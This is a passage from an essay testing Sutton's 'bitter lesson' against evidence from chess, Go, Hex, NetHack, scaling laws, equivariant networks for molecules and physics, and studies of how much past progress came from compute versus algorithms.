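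The network's inputs are basic facts such as which piece is on which square, and most chess moves change only a few of them. When a knight moves, the program can therefore keep the sums from the network's first layer, subtract the weights for the knight's old square, and add the weights for its new one. This made the network fast enough for an ordinary processor, although the hand-written function was still faster. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the version with the network was still stronger, by 93 Elo points in one test of 60,000 games and 89 in another of 40,000.

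The early networks were trained on millions of positions scored by moderately deep searches that used hand-written evaluation. They in effect compressed what human chess knowledge and search could produce together. A network could outperform the hand-written evaluation because a search of several plies corrects many of that evaluation's errors, and the network learned to predict the corrected scores directly.

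The developers stopped changing the old function but kept it in case it proved useful. In 2023 they deleted it, along with about a quarter of the program's code. By then the program used it only for positions that were nearly decided, where speed mattered more than accuracy. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened the program by between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo points. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* calls it probably the best function of its kind and says that the hope of using it to improve the network had not been realized. By then, the program was about 250 Elo points weaker when it used the old function for every position instead of the network, according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* documentation.

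That gap grew from about 90 points to 250, but people had stopped working on hand-written evaluation, so the growth does not show that it had reached a plateau. The tiny loss of strength when the hand-written evaluation was removed is better evidence, because it shows that decades of chess knowledge written as rules added almost nothing to a good learned evaluation.

Stockfish has since brought back some human knowledge as inputs to the network. Version 18, released in 2026, added inputs that record which pieces are under threat, and the project reports a gain of up to 46 Elo points over version 17. Version 19, released later the same year, removed some of these inputs as redundant and added others that describe pairs of pawns. The project reports a further gain of up to 44 points. Both releases also made other changes, so it is unknown how much of each gain came from the new inputs. People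 still choose which features are easy for the network to use, but the value given to those features is learned in training.

The source of the training scores has also changed. The newest networks learn from hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Volunteers built Leela, modelling it on methods that DeepMind first developed for Go.

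### Go before AlphaGo

The approach that worked in chess worked poorly in Go. Players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points and try to surround territory. A player typically has around 250 legal moves, so searching even a few plies ahead takes a lot of computation. Nobody could write a good evaluation function either, since one stone can decide whether a group of twenty survives. Programmers wrote large collections of patterns and special procedures for local fights, but in 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur and Go programmer, gave one of the best programs a head start of 29 stones and still won.

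Progress came in 2006 from Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in his program Crazy Stone. It estimates the value of a position by finishing the game many times with more or less random moves and counting the wins. The program then spends more of its trials on moves that have done well, while still giving some to moves it has hardly tried. A common rule, published the same year, chooses the move with the highest value of

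w/n + c·√(ln N / n)

where w is the number of wins after that move, n the number of trials of it, N the number of trials of all moves, and c a constant. Suppose move A has won 60 of 100 trials and move B has won 6 of 10. With c = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and B scores 0.60 + 0.69 = 1.29. The program tries B next, because its 60 percent is much less certain.

Monte Carlo tree search needs no evaluation function and improves with more trials, which fits Sutton's account. It also improved greatly when human knowledge guided the trials. In 2007 Coulom used records of human games to estimate how much strong players favored different small patterns of stones. On a small 9 × 9 board, adding these patterns raised Crazy Stone's score against GNU Go, a program built on hand-written knowledge, from about 38 percent to 91 percent. By the early 2010s the best programs could beat professionals when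 given a head start of four or five stones. Both general search and patterns from human play contributed to these programs' strength.

AlphaGo, which DeepMind announced in 2016, kept the tree search and replaced much of the rest with neural networks. One network learned to predict expert moves from 30 million positions in human games on an internet Go server, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Another network learned from the resulting games to estimate who would win. The inputs still included hand-designed features, such as whether a ladder (a chase across the board) would succeed. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 and then Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1.

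### Human games against self-play

In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, starting from random play. At each move it ran a tree search guided by its network, then trained the network to predict the move the search selected and the eventual winner. A better network improved the next search, which produced better training examples.

David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind compared the self-taught network with one of the same design trained on human games. The human-trained network was far stronger at first, when the self-taught one was still playing almost at random, but the self-taught network overtook it within the first 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves throughout, even after it became the weaker player.

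After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after three days it won a match against that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days gave the ratings below.

| Program | Human games in training | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
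| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |

Of the evidence for the bitter lesson, this experiment most clearly shows human knowledge leading early and losing later, because the network design was held fixed. But the two learners had different amounts of data. The collection of human games stayed the same size, while AlphaGo Zero produced 4.9 million games in its first three days, using 1,600 simulations to choose each move. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed stock of human data can stop yielding improvement, but not that starting from human games would have harmed a learner that went on to play itself.

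The comparison between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero comes closest to testing whether human knowledge limits a program's strength. Master used nearly the same algorithm and kind of network as Zero, but it started from human games and had hand-designed input features. Zero beat it 89–11. This result is consistent with human knowledge limiting Master, though their training runs also differed in other ways. Zero's lead of 327 Elo points is also small next to the 1,119 points between Master and the version that played Lee Sedol, and both of those versions had learned from human games.

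Much of that larger gap came from human ideas about method. Silver and colleagues tried four network designs on the same set of self-play games. Adding shortcut connections between layers, a technique from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points. Using one network both to suggest moves and to predict the winner added around 600 more. These are general methods, like a better optimizer, and contain no knowledge of Go. DeepMind had also built the rules, the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing, and convolution into the program.

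### KataGo's price list

Self-play at this scale took an enormous amount of computation. In 2019 David Wu, then at the trading firm Jane Street, set out to reduce that amount with KataGo. It reached the strength of an earlier open replication of DeepMind's work with about one-fiftieth of the computation. Wu then ran ablations, removing one improvement at a time from shorter training runs and estimating how much more computation the weakened version needed to reach the same strength.

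| Improvement | Compute needed without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting who will own each point, and the final score | 1.65 times |
| Letting the network pool information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific input features | 1.55 times |
| Using a full search on only some moves | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's next move as well | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try more moves, then correcting for it | 1.25 times |

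The Go-specific inputs include how many free points a group of stones has and whether a chase will succeed. Their factor of 1.55 equals less than eight months of compute growth if compute doubles every year. The first row is also partly human knowledge, because predicting ownership makes sense only in a game about territory. Both rows together are worth a factor of about 2.6. The other four rows, which could apply more widely, multiply to about 3.6.

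For a volunteer project with limited hardware, cutting compute by more than half is well worth adding a few features. A project with three times the compute could do without them. Wu's ablations used short runs and he did not measure scaling exponents, so we can't tell whether the saving is the same at every scale. His results do show that Go knowledge still helped a modern self-taught program when it was supplied as extra information the network could ignore.

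### Trading training for search in Hex

Andy Jones, an independent researcher, measured the scaling directly in 2021. Go requires too much compute for hundreds of training runs, so he used Hex, in which players take turns claiming hexagons and try to connect opposite sides of the board. Hex has no draws and can be played on a board of any size. Jones trained agents in the style of AlphaGo Zero on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, using many network sizes and training lengths.

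The best achievable strength followed the same pattern on every board. Very small amounts of training compute achieved little. Strength then rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, until it levelled off at perfect play. Each step up in board size required about seven times as much compute to reach perfect play. The pattern was regular enough for results on small boards to predict those on larger ones.

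AlphaGo Zero learns through a feedback loop, in which a better player produces better lessons for itself. In Jones's results, this way of learning produced Elo gains that followed a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Each gain of 500 points took ten times as much compute as the last, so returns diminished on the Elo scale. Measured by the odds of winning, returns grew slightly, because a 500-point lead multiplies the odds by about 18 for ten times the compute. Newborn's 100 points per doubling in chess is about 330 per tenfold increase, which multiplies the odds by only seven, so returns there diminished on both scales. Whether returns "compound" in these games thus depends partly on the scale used, and in every case they stop at perfect play.

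Jones also varied how much trained agents searched before each move. Each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search. For example, an agent that needs 150 search steps per move could be replaced by one with ten times the training compute that needs only 10. Which agent uses less compute overall depends on how many games it will play, because training happens once and search happens at every move. This supports Sutton's pairing of search and learning as two ways to use compute. However, training can replace search only until the agent is down to one step per move, and Jones tested the trade-off on only one simple game.

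### NetHack

NetHack is the best-known game in which hand-written programs beat learned ones. In this 1987 computer game, a character explores a dungeon of more than 50 levels, fights monsters, and tries to retrieve an amulet and escape with it. Each game generates a new dungeon, and death is permanent. A good game takes tens of thousands of moves, and even experienced players usually lose.

In 2021 researchers at Facebook and elsewhere ran the NetHack Challenge, and entrants could use any method. No program came close to winning the game, but the hand-written entries scored well above the neural networks. The best hand-written entry, AutoAscend, had a median score more than four times that of the best neural network, according to a 2023 analysis by Ulyana Piterbarg, Lerrel Pinto and Rob Fergus at New York University.

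One reason is that NetHack rarely rewards a player for taking the first step towards something useful. For example, a character close to death can pray and will usually recover completely if it has not prayed recently. A programmer can write that as one rule, but a learner has to pray by chance at the right moment, survive, and then work out which of its thousands of actions saved it. AutoAscend contained many such rules, taken from decades of players' experience, and a set of priorities for switching between fighting, eating, exploring and other activities. NetHack runs fast enough for a learner to practise for billions of moves, so computing power was not the obvious obstacle.

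Piterbarg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by training networks on AutoAscend's own games. They recorded which strategy the program was using at each moment, so that the networks could learn its priorities as well as its moves. The best resulting network outplayed all earlier neural players but remained behind AutoAscend. Larger networks and more examples helped too little to suggest that scale would be enough. In 2024 Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues started with a network trained by imitation and let it practise, while keeping it from forgetting what it had already learned. With one type of character, this doubled the previous best score for a neural network, from about 5,000 points to over 10,000.

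Language models brought a different kind of knowledge, since their training data included players' guides. When the BALROG benchmark appeared in late 2024, the best model it tested averaged about 1.5 percent progress through NetHack. The models often failed to apply their knowledge during play. Some died from eating rotten food, although they could explain when asked that it was dangerous. General-purpose models have improved so much since then that these scores are a poor guide to what an agent could do in 2026.

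Hand-written knowledge clearly won the contest, even though the learners had far more data available than they could use. This result contradicts the idea that plentiful practice is always enough, but it is consistent with Sutton's claim about the long run, which allows for such wins. The best learned players have been gaining on AutoAscend, a hand-written program that nobody is known to have kept improving. The neural players that did best also started by copying AutoAscend, so in this game hand-written rules have so far been a source of training data for the learners.

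### What the rules supply

Chess, Go and Hex offer a learner three things that most problems do not. The rules are short and exact, so a program can try any line of play and be certain where it leads. Only computation limits how much the program can practice. The winner is always clear. AlphaGo Zero needed all three to replace human games with about five million games against itself, played over three days. A hospital cannot generate patients in this way to learn from its mistakes.

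DeepMind loosened the first of these requirements in 2019 with MuZero, which matched its predecessors' strength in chess and Go without using the rules during its search. Instead, it learned to predict what mattered about future positions. But it still trained on a perfect copy of the game, which identified the legal moves in the current position and the winner. People had to supply that copy, and nobody knows how to write one for translation or driving.

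A clear score can also hide weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which was by then far stronger than any human. Their program was poor at Go in general, yet it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the danger until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat a top program in 14 games out of 15. Any competent player can see that such a group is about to be captured. KataGo had not learned to see this, even though millions of games against itself had raised its rating enormously, because the attack never came up in those games.

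## Experiments on neural networks with built-in structure

KataGo's Go-specific inputs cut its training compute by about a third, but Wu measured this reduction at only one scale. Researchers have to train networks at many scales and compare the curves to find out whether a human design gives a constant-factor gain or a higher scaling exponent.

### Scaling laws for language

Early evidence suggested that built-in structure reduces error by a constant factor. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on datasets of many sizes. In each field the error followed a power law in the amount of data. Better architectures (the layouts of the networks) lowered the error but did not change the exponent. Two very different speech recognizers, for example, both had exponents of about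 0.3.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted such laws to language models, which learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. When only one resource was limiting, error fell with the number of weights N as N^(−0.076) and with the number of training tokens D as D^(−0.095). For compute, the exponent was the 0.05 mentioned earlier. Doubling the weights cut the error by 5 percent, and doubling the data cut it by 6 percent. The network's depth and width mattered little when the number of weights was fixed.

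Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, and the other two terms are the errors from having too few weights and too little training. Hoffmann's team estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Training compute C is proportional to N·D, so on a fixed compute budget, a larger network gets less training. As C grows, the best balance between the two shrinks both terms at the same rate, and the error above the floor falls as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β), or about 0.15.

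The two laws imply different choices of network size and training data. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's team would have made the network 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann's team would have increased both about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's team tested its law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with about the same compute on far less text.

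Kaplan's law has no floor, which can account for much of the gap between the compute exponents of 0.05 and 0.15. Suppose the total error is 2.5 and the floor is 1.69, the estimate from Hoffmann's team. Only about a third of the total can then shrink, so an exponent of 0.15 for that part appears as about 0.05 for the whole. Exponents from two experiments are comparable only if both treat the floor the same way.

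Liu and Gore argue that the exponents of today's language models are fixed. They trace one of them to softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, which makes the error from too little training fall with an exponent of 1/3 regardless of the data. In their account, even the multipliers respond weakly to some design choices. For example, the ratio of a network's width to its depth can be anywhere from about 20 to 180 while adding less than 5 percent to the error above the floor.

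The older finding has exceptions, even in language. *Coupled Scaling* cites experiments by Yi Tay and colleagues in which the ranking of language-model architectures changed with scale, which could not happen if each architecture only multiplied the error by its own constant. The replacement of LSTMs, an older type of language network, by Transformers may be another exception.

### What it means to build in rotation

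Sutton listed symmetries among the things people should not build in. Language has few exact symmetries, so the best tests of this advice come from physics.

A water molecule can be described by the x, y and z coordinates of its three atoms. If the molecule is rotated by a quarter-turn, the coordinates change, but its energy stays the same and the forces on the atoms rotate with it. Researchers call a network equivariant if its predictions are guaranteed to rotate with the input in this way.

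Ordinary networks give no such guarantee. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, show why with a standard step that replaces negative numbers with zero. The step leaves the arrow (1, 1) unchanged, but a half-turn makes the arrow (−1, −1), which the step converts to (0, 0).

Equivariant networks avoid such steps. Some use only distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change, while others pass vectors from layer to layer and only scale or add them. The main alternative is data augmentation, in which an ordinary network trains on randomly rotated copies of the examples until it learns approximately how the answers rotate with the input.

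### Colliding objects: a constant lead

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard Transformer, in which every element of the input can draw on every other, with an equivariant Transformer of similar design. The team simulated 400,000 scenes, each with three to ten rigid objects falling and colliding. The networks had to predict the objects' next positions from their positions at two moments. Training budgets ranged from 10^16 to 10^19 operations, and the team tried several combinations of network size and training length for each budget.

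The equivariant network had about half the error at every budget. The fitted laws were:

- standard: L = 1.03·C^(−0.268)
- equivariant: L = 0.14·C^(−0.236)

The two exponents agree within their margins of error, so this looks like a constant-factor gain. The gain is large, because halving the error at these exponents takes 13 to 19 times the compute. If the small difference between the exponents were real, the lead would shrink from 2.3-fold to 1.8-fold over the range tested, and the curves would cross at about 10^27 operations, a hundred million times the largest budget in the experiment. The margins of error are also consistent with a lead that never disappears.

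Two networks can have similar compute exponents but scale very differently with size and training length. In Hoffmann's formula, the exponent for network size was 0.91 for the standard network and 0.35 for the equivariant one, while the exponents for training length were 0.38 and 0.73, respectively. The equivariant network thus gained less from additional weights and more from additional training, and these differences nearly cancelled out in the compute exponent.

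In a second experiment, Brehmer and colleagues fixed compute at 10^18 operations and varied the number of different training examples. The equivariant network's lead over a standard network without data augmentation grew as the data became scarcer. When the training data was augmented with random rotations, the standard network did about as well as the equivariant one, provided it went through the same examples thousands of times. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network kept its lead.

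However, that lead is measured per operation, and two networks with the same operation count could differ tenfold in training time. The equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently, and a tenfold slowdown would cancel most of a gain worth 13 to 19 times the compute. Better software might remove the slowdown, but someone choosing between the two networks today has to account for it.

The standard network also contained human knowledge. Both networks ignored the order in which the parts of a scene were listed, and both moved each object as a rigid whole. The team had added the rigidity constraint because it improved accuracy substantially in early tests. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding one more assumption to a network that already had several.

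### Forces between atoms: a growing lead

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) got a more striking result in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained four neural network architectures on up to 34 million examples to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom, which normally require slow quantum-mechanical calculations. In all four, each atom repeatedly receives information from its neighbours, but the architectures differ in how they handle geometry. The last column of the table follows from the fitted exponents.

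| Network | Geometry it works with | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw differences in position | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Distances, and arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances, and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Arrows and more detailed directional patterns | 0.403 | 6 times |

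According to the fitted curves, the unconstrained network's error is 2.4 times eSEN's at 10^16 operations and 4.4 times at 10^17. The advantage of built-in structure therefore grows with compute, contrary to Sutton's account. The slopes ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured hours of training on identical chips instead of operations. There was also a large difference between the unconstrained network and eSEN on a smaller but more varied collection of molecules.

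They then tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry in other ways. In one test, they added a penalty for errors on five rotated copies of each molecule. The network learned slightly more from each molecule, but each one took six times the compute, and the compute exponent did not change. Averaging the finished network's predictions over rotated copies helped only a little and did not change the exponent for network size.

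Augmentation did help when data was scarce. With 1 percent of the molecules and 100 passes through them, the unconstrained network eventually began to memorize its examples, and its error stopped following the power law. Random rotations restored the exponent of about 0.14, as fresh data would have done, but eSEN's lead continued to grow.

### Why the exponent rose

EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotation exactly, but their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40. They differ in how much detail about the arrangement of neighbouring atoms they can represent. Even within eSEN, allowing finer directional patterns raised the exponent, although the coarser version was just as symmetric. Symmetry therefore doesn't fully explain the results in the table, which Ngo and Ravanbakhsh present as showing that more symmetry means better scaling.

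Theory also suggests that accounting for rotation is too small a change to explain the improvement. In the formula for kernel regression given earlier, the data exponent is s/(s + d/2), where d is the dimension of the input. The average molecule in this dataset has 27 atoms, so it has 81 coordinates, and rotation makes three of them redundant. With s = 3, reducing d from 81 to 78 raises the exponent by about 4 percent. The measured exponent rose much more, from 0.31 for the unconstrained network to 0.75 for eSEN. Neural networks need not follow that formula, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note the same mismatch and say that a new theory is needed.

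Rotated training examples may have been such a poor substitute for built-in equivariance because similar small groups of atoms recur within and across molecules, facing in different directions. As Lippmann and Hamprecht explain, some equivariant designs treat all copies of such a group alike. Rotating a whole molecule turns every group together, so it gives a network no examples of one group turning relative to another. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did not test this explanation.

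The two studies probably disagree partly because their tasks differ. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that their equivariant network can represent free motion and gravity very compactly, but that detecting collisions takes much the same computation in either network. Such a network would start well ahead and then improve at an ordinary rate. Forces between atoms, however, depend on distances and angles throughout, so better handling of geometry could keep improving results.

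The studies also differ in how well they isolate the effect of symmetry. Brehmer and colleagues matched two Transformers as closely as they could, so theirs is the cleaner test. The four molecular networks differ in depth, in the number of atoms that contribute to each message, and in many other ways, so their exponents reflect whole designs rather than symmetry alone.

### How far to trust the steeper slope

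Ngo and Ravanbakhsh ran each network on a single GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. Their largest eSEN network had 3.7 million weights, only about eight times as many as their smallest. The unconstrained network had up to 79 million weights, and its largest run took about 4 × 10^17 operations, well below the 10^19 that Brehmer and colleagues reached. A trend that looks straight over this range may bend at larger scales.

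They also set the floor to zero when they fitted the compute exponents. If all four networks shared a higher floor, that mistake would work against their conclusion, because the most accurate network would be closest to the floor and its curve would flatten most. A floor that affected only the unconstrained network would be more damaging. That network had five layers, because deeper versions did worse, while eSEN had twelve. If five layers limited its accuracy, its curve would look shallow even if rotation made no difference. But in a separate fit that let the floor vary, the estimate was close to zero for all four architectures.

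Ramani and Jain's result with optimizers suggests that training methods are another possible cause. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used the same kind of optimizer throughout and tuned the unconstrained network's settings, so they did not obviously neglect that network. But they tuned at about a million weights, and a training method that suits one architecture may not be the best for another.

Their attempt to train a plain Transformer shows how much this can matter. Their network soon stopped improving, but Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, got a plain Transformer to work on four million molecules from the same collection.

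### Plain networks catch up

Kreiman and colleagues used a language-model architecture with almost no changes. They first trained it to predict molecular data one token at a time, as a language model predicts text, and then to predict energies and forces directly. Their largest version, with a billion weights, achieved competitive accuracy using the same training compute as an eSEN network with six million weights. It also took less time to train and run, because today's chips and software are well suited to Transformers.

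The network had learned almost perfectly to rotate its predicted forces with the molecule. The team rotated the forces predicted for a molecule and compared them with the forces predicted for the rotated molecule. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the average similarity was above 0.99. Error also fell predictably with scale, and the team used results from networks with up to 90 million weights to correctly forecast the performance of one with 306 million. The team did not fit a scaling exponent for eSEN under the same conditions, so the experiment does not rule out that eSEN would outperform this network with more compute.

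Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, reached state-of-the-art accuracy in materials science without building in rotational symmetry. Their network of 730 million weights roughly tied with eSEN at identifying stable materials and was better at predicting atomic vibrations. On a benchmark of seven groups of molecules, another version had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven and lower force errors in five. It needed three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less compute, and the team estimates that total training compute was about the same.

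These results show that a large, well-trained plain network can match a good equivariant one at today's scale. This weakens the practical case for building rotational symmetry into a network more than it weakens the finding about exponents. The match would be hard to explain if the gap between 0.14 and 0.40 applied to all plain networks, but it is easier to explain if the low exponent came from one weak architecture.

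*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a wider trend towards plain Transformers with data augmentation in large scientific models. The best-known case is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. Developers report similar performance from simpler code and less computation.

In smaller experiments, the result can depend on how the networks are compared. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), an equivariant network reached a target accuracy that a network trained with augmentation could not. But the equivariant network in effect averaged over transformed copies of each input when it made a prediction, and the augmented network matched it exactly when it did the same. A fair test therefore has to give both networks equal compute for prediction as well as for training.

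*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) tests what happens when the training examples cover only some orientations. A plain network did not extend the symmetry to unseen orientations, even with up to 313 times the weights of an equivariant network and 16 times as many different scenes. The networks were tiny, and the problem is easy to avoid by rotating the examples all the way round. But doing that also uses human knowledge of the symmetry, by putting it in the data instead of the network.

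Lippmann and Hamprecht find the overall evidence conflicting. In some of the work they review, including their own, models with built-in symmetry improved faster as data grew, while models trained with data augmentation were more accurate when data was scarce. This contradicts the usual advice to build in assumptions when data is scarce and drop them when it is plentiful. They reject any general rule for or against equivariance and call for more direct comparisons.

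### Laws of physics and rules of thumb

Rotational symmetry is exactly true, unlike most of the knowledge that people have put into AI systems. Turning an isolated molecule never changes its energy, so no amount of training data will contain an exception to this rule. Building it into a network therefore cannot impose a minimum error the way a false spelling rule does.

The same networks also contain rules of thumb. Three of the four architectures that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested ignore atoms more than 6 ångströms away (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and use at most 30 neighbours. Distant atoms usually matter little, but electric forces do not stop at a fixed distance. Kreiman and colleagues set no such limit on their Transformer. Its early layers concentrated on atoms at distances close to the limits people normally choose, while its later layers drew on more distant atoms when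 an atom was isolated. Sutton's warning applies better to the fixed limit than to rotation, because the limit is a simplification that a learner with enough data can improve on.

People can also apply a true symmetry in the wrong place. Near the ground, falling objects do not behave the same way in every orientation, because gravity pulls in one direction. Brehmer and colleagues gave their networks the direction of gravity as an input and rotated it along with the scene. Without that input, a network that treated all directions alike could not predict which way things fall, however much compute it used.

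Some symmetries are much harder to learn than others. Bigi and colleagues estimate how many transformed copies of an example a network would need to learn each one. They estimate one extra copy for mirror images of the whole structure and about 20,000 for rotations, which is feasible with a large dataset. The order in which the atoms are listed is also arbitrary, and 30 neighbours can be listed in about 10^32 orders. Nearly all current networks of this kind are therefore designed to give the same output whatever the order.

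This count underestimates what networks can learn, because they generalize from the copies they see. Kreiman and colleagues deliberately gave their Transformer an arbitrary numbering of the atoms. After training, shuffling the numbers changed its energy predictions by less than 5 percent of its usual error. They still recommend building this symmetry in, since it is easy. A Transformer has it from the start unless someone adds information about position.

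Sutton's advice to leave out symmetries therefore fails as a general rule. Leaving out indifference to order would save nothing, and none of these experiments shows a true symmetry causing a plateau. The advice is more defensible for rotation, mainly because exactly equivariant networks need specialized operations that run slowly on current chips, and they can be difficult to train. This supports Sutton's argument that human knowledge makes methods more complicated and less able to use computation. But these problems lie in the hardware and software, and engineers could fix them without giving up the symmetry. eSEN already uses a method that turns each pair of atoms to a standard direction, which eliminates most of the slow arithmetic and keeps the symmetry.

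## How much of past progress came from compute

An experimenter can test one design choice by holding everything else fixed. Explaining decades of progress in a whole field is harder, because the computers and the programs improved at the same time. The usual method is statistical. Researchers collect records of many systems, with the year, compute and performance of each, and fit an equation such as

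P = a + b·log₁₀(C) + c·t

Here P is performance, C is compute and t is the year. The number b is the gain from ten times the compute, and c is the yearly gain from everything else, including better algorithms.

The main weakness of this method is that b and c are hard to tell apart when compute rises steadily. Suppose compute grows by 38 percent a year, which adds 0.14 to log₁₀(C), and performance rises by 37.6 points a year. Then we know only that 0.14·b + c = 37.6. The data would fit equally well if ten times the compute added 242 points and other improvements added about 4 points a year, or if those figures were 121 and about 21. If every system followed the trend exactly, no amount of data could separate b from c. That requires systems that depart from the trend, such as a new program on a slow computer.

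### Five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of compute and performance for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five, performance improved roughly linearly as compute grew exponentially.

| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained by compute | Data points |
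|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature three days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration by BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

The figures in the example above come from chess programs released between 1957 and 2019. Their compute grew by 38 percent a year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase, that growth would add 34 points a year. The programs actually gained 37.6 points a year, so compute appears to account for nine-tenths of the progress.

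That share is probably too high. Thompson and colleagues left the year out of their chess equation, which amounts to setting c to zero, so any steady improvement in algorithms was counted as an effect of compute. They also measured compute in positions examined per second, so making the code faster on the same machine counted as more compute. They cite a calculation that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 100 MHz computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue did. That is hard to reconcile with better algorithms having contributed only a tenth of the progress.

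The researchers partly concede the point in their conclusion, where they say the contribution of computing power includes "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". The range of 49 to 94 percent therefore covers both compute and some of the human ideas that made it useful.

The percentages measure how closely the systems follow the fitted line, not compute's share of the progress. In Go, compute almost doubled every year, which at 246 Elo points per tenfold increase implies a gain of about 71 points a year. Programs gained an average of 84 points a year over a somewhat longer period. This suggests that compute accounts for most of the progress in Go as well. It explains only 49 percent of the variation because programs with similar compute differed widely in strength.

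The oil results show that the effects of two large, opposite trends are very difficult to measure separately when both grow over the same period. BP's compute grew about 200,000-fold from 1999 to 2020, which at 43 points per tenfold increase should have raised its success rate by 228 percentage points, though a success rate can't rise by more than 100. The equation offsets this with a term for drilling becoming harder as the company used up the easier sites, which lowers the success rate by 14 points a year, or 294 points in total. The researchers had also meant to include three other oil companies, but the data were too sparse or unreliable.

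Thompson and colleagues have evidence that compute causes better performance. The US weather agency tests whether a forecast improves if a calculation that must normally finish in one hour runs for two. Organizations in these fields also spent far more on computers over time, even as prices fell, which would make little sense if the extra compute didn't help. This evidence shows that more compute improves a given program's results, but not how much of the historical improvement would have happened if the old programs had simply been given more compute.

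### Old programs on new computers

Running the old programs again is a better way to find out. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) did this for programs that solve SAT, or satisfiability, a basic problem in computer science. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. For example, "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C" are all satisfied if A and C are true and B is false. The number of possible combinations doubles with each new variable. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things.

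The team took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and ran all six on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved.

| Solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one, and Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. The new computer alone added 27 solved problems and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains.

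Compute's share of the progress therefore depends on which improvement is counted first. If the computer improves first, hardware gets credit for 27 problems and software for 111. If the solvers improve first, hardware gets credit for 97 and software for 41. A common compromise is to average over the two orders, which gives 45 percent of the credit to hardware and 55 percent to software. These averages are called Shapley values, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint gain. The split meets formal conditions for fairness, but it hides how much each factor depended on the other.

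The experiment has other limits. The new solvers on the new computer came close to solving all 200 problems, so harder problems might have shown a larger gain. The team had to exclude many recent problems that were too big for the old machine. MapleSat, which won a 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, perhaps because its developers had tuned it for modern hardware.

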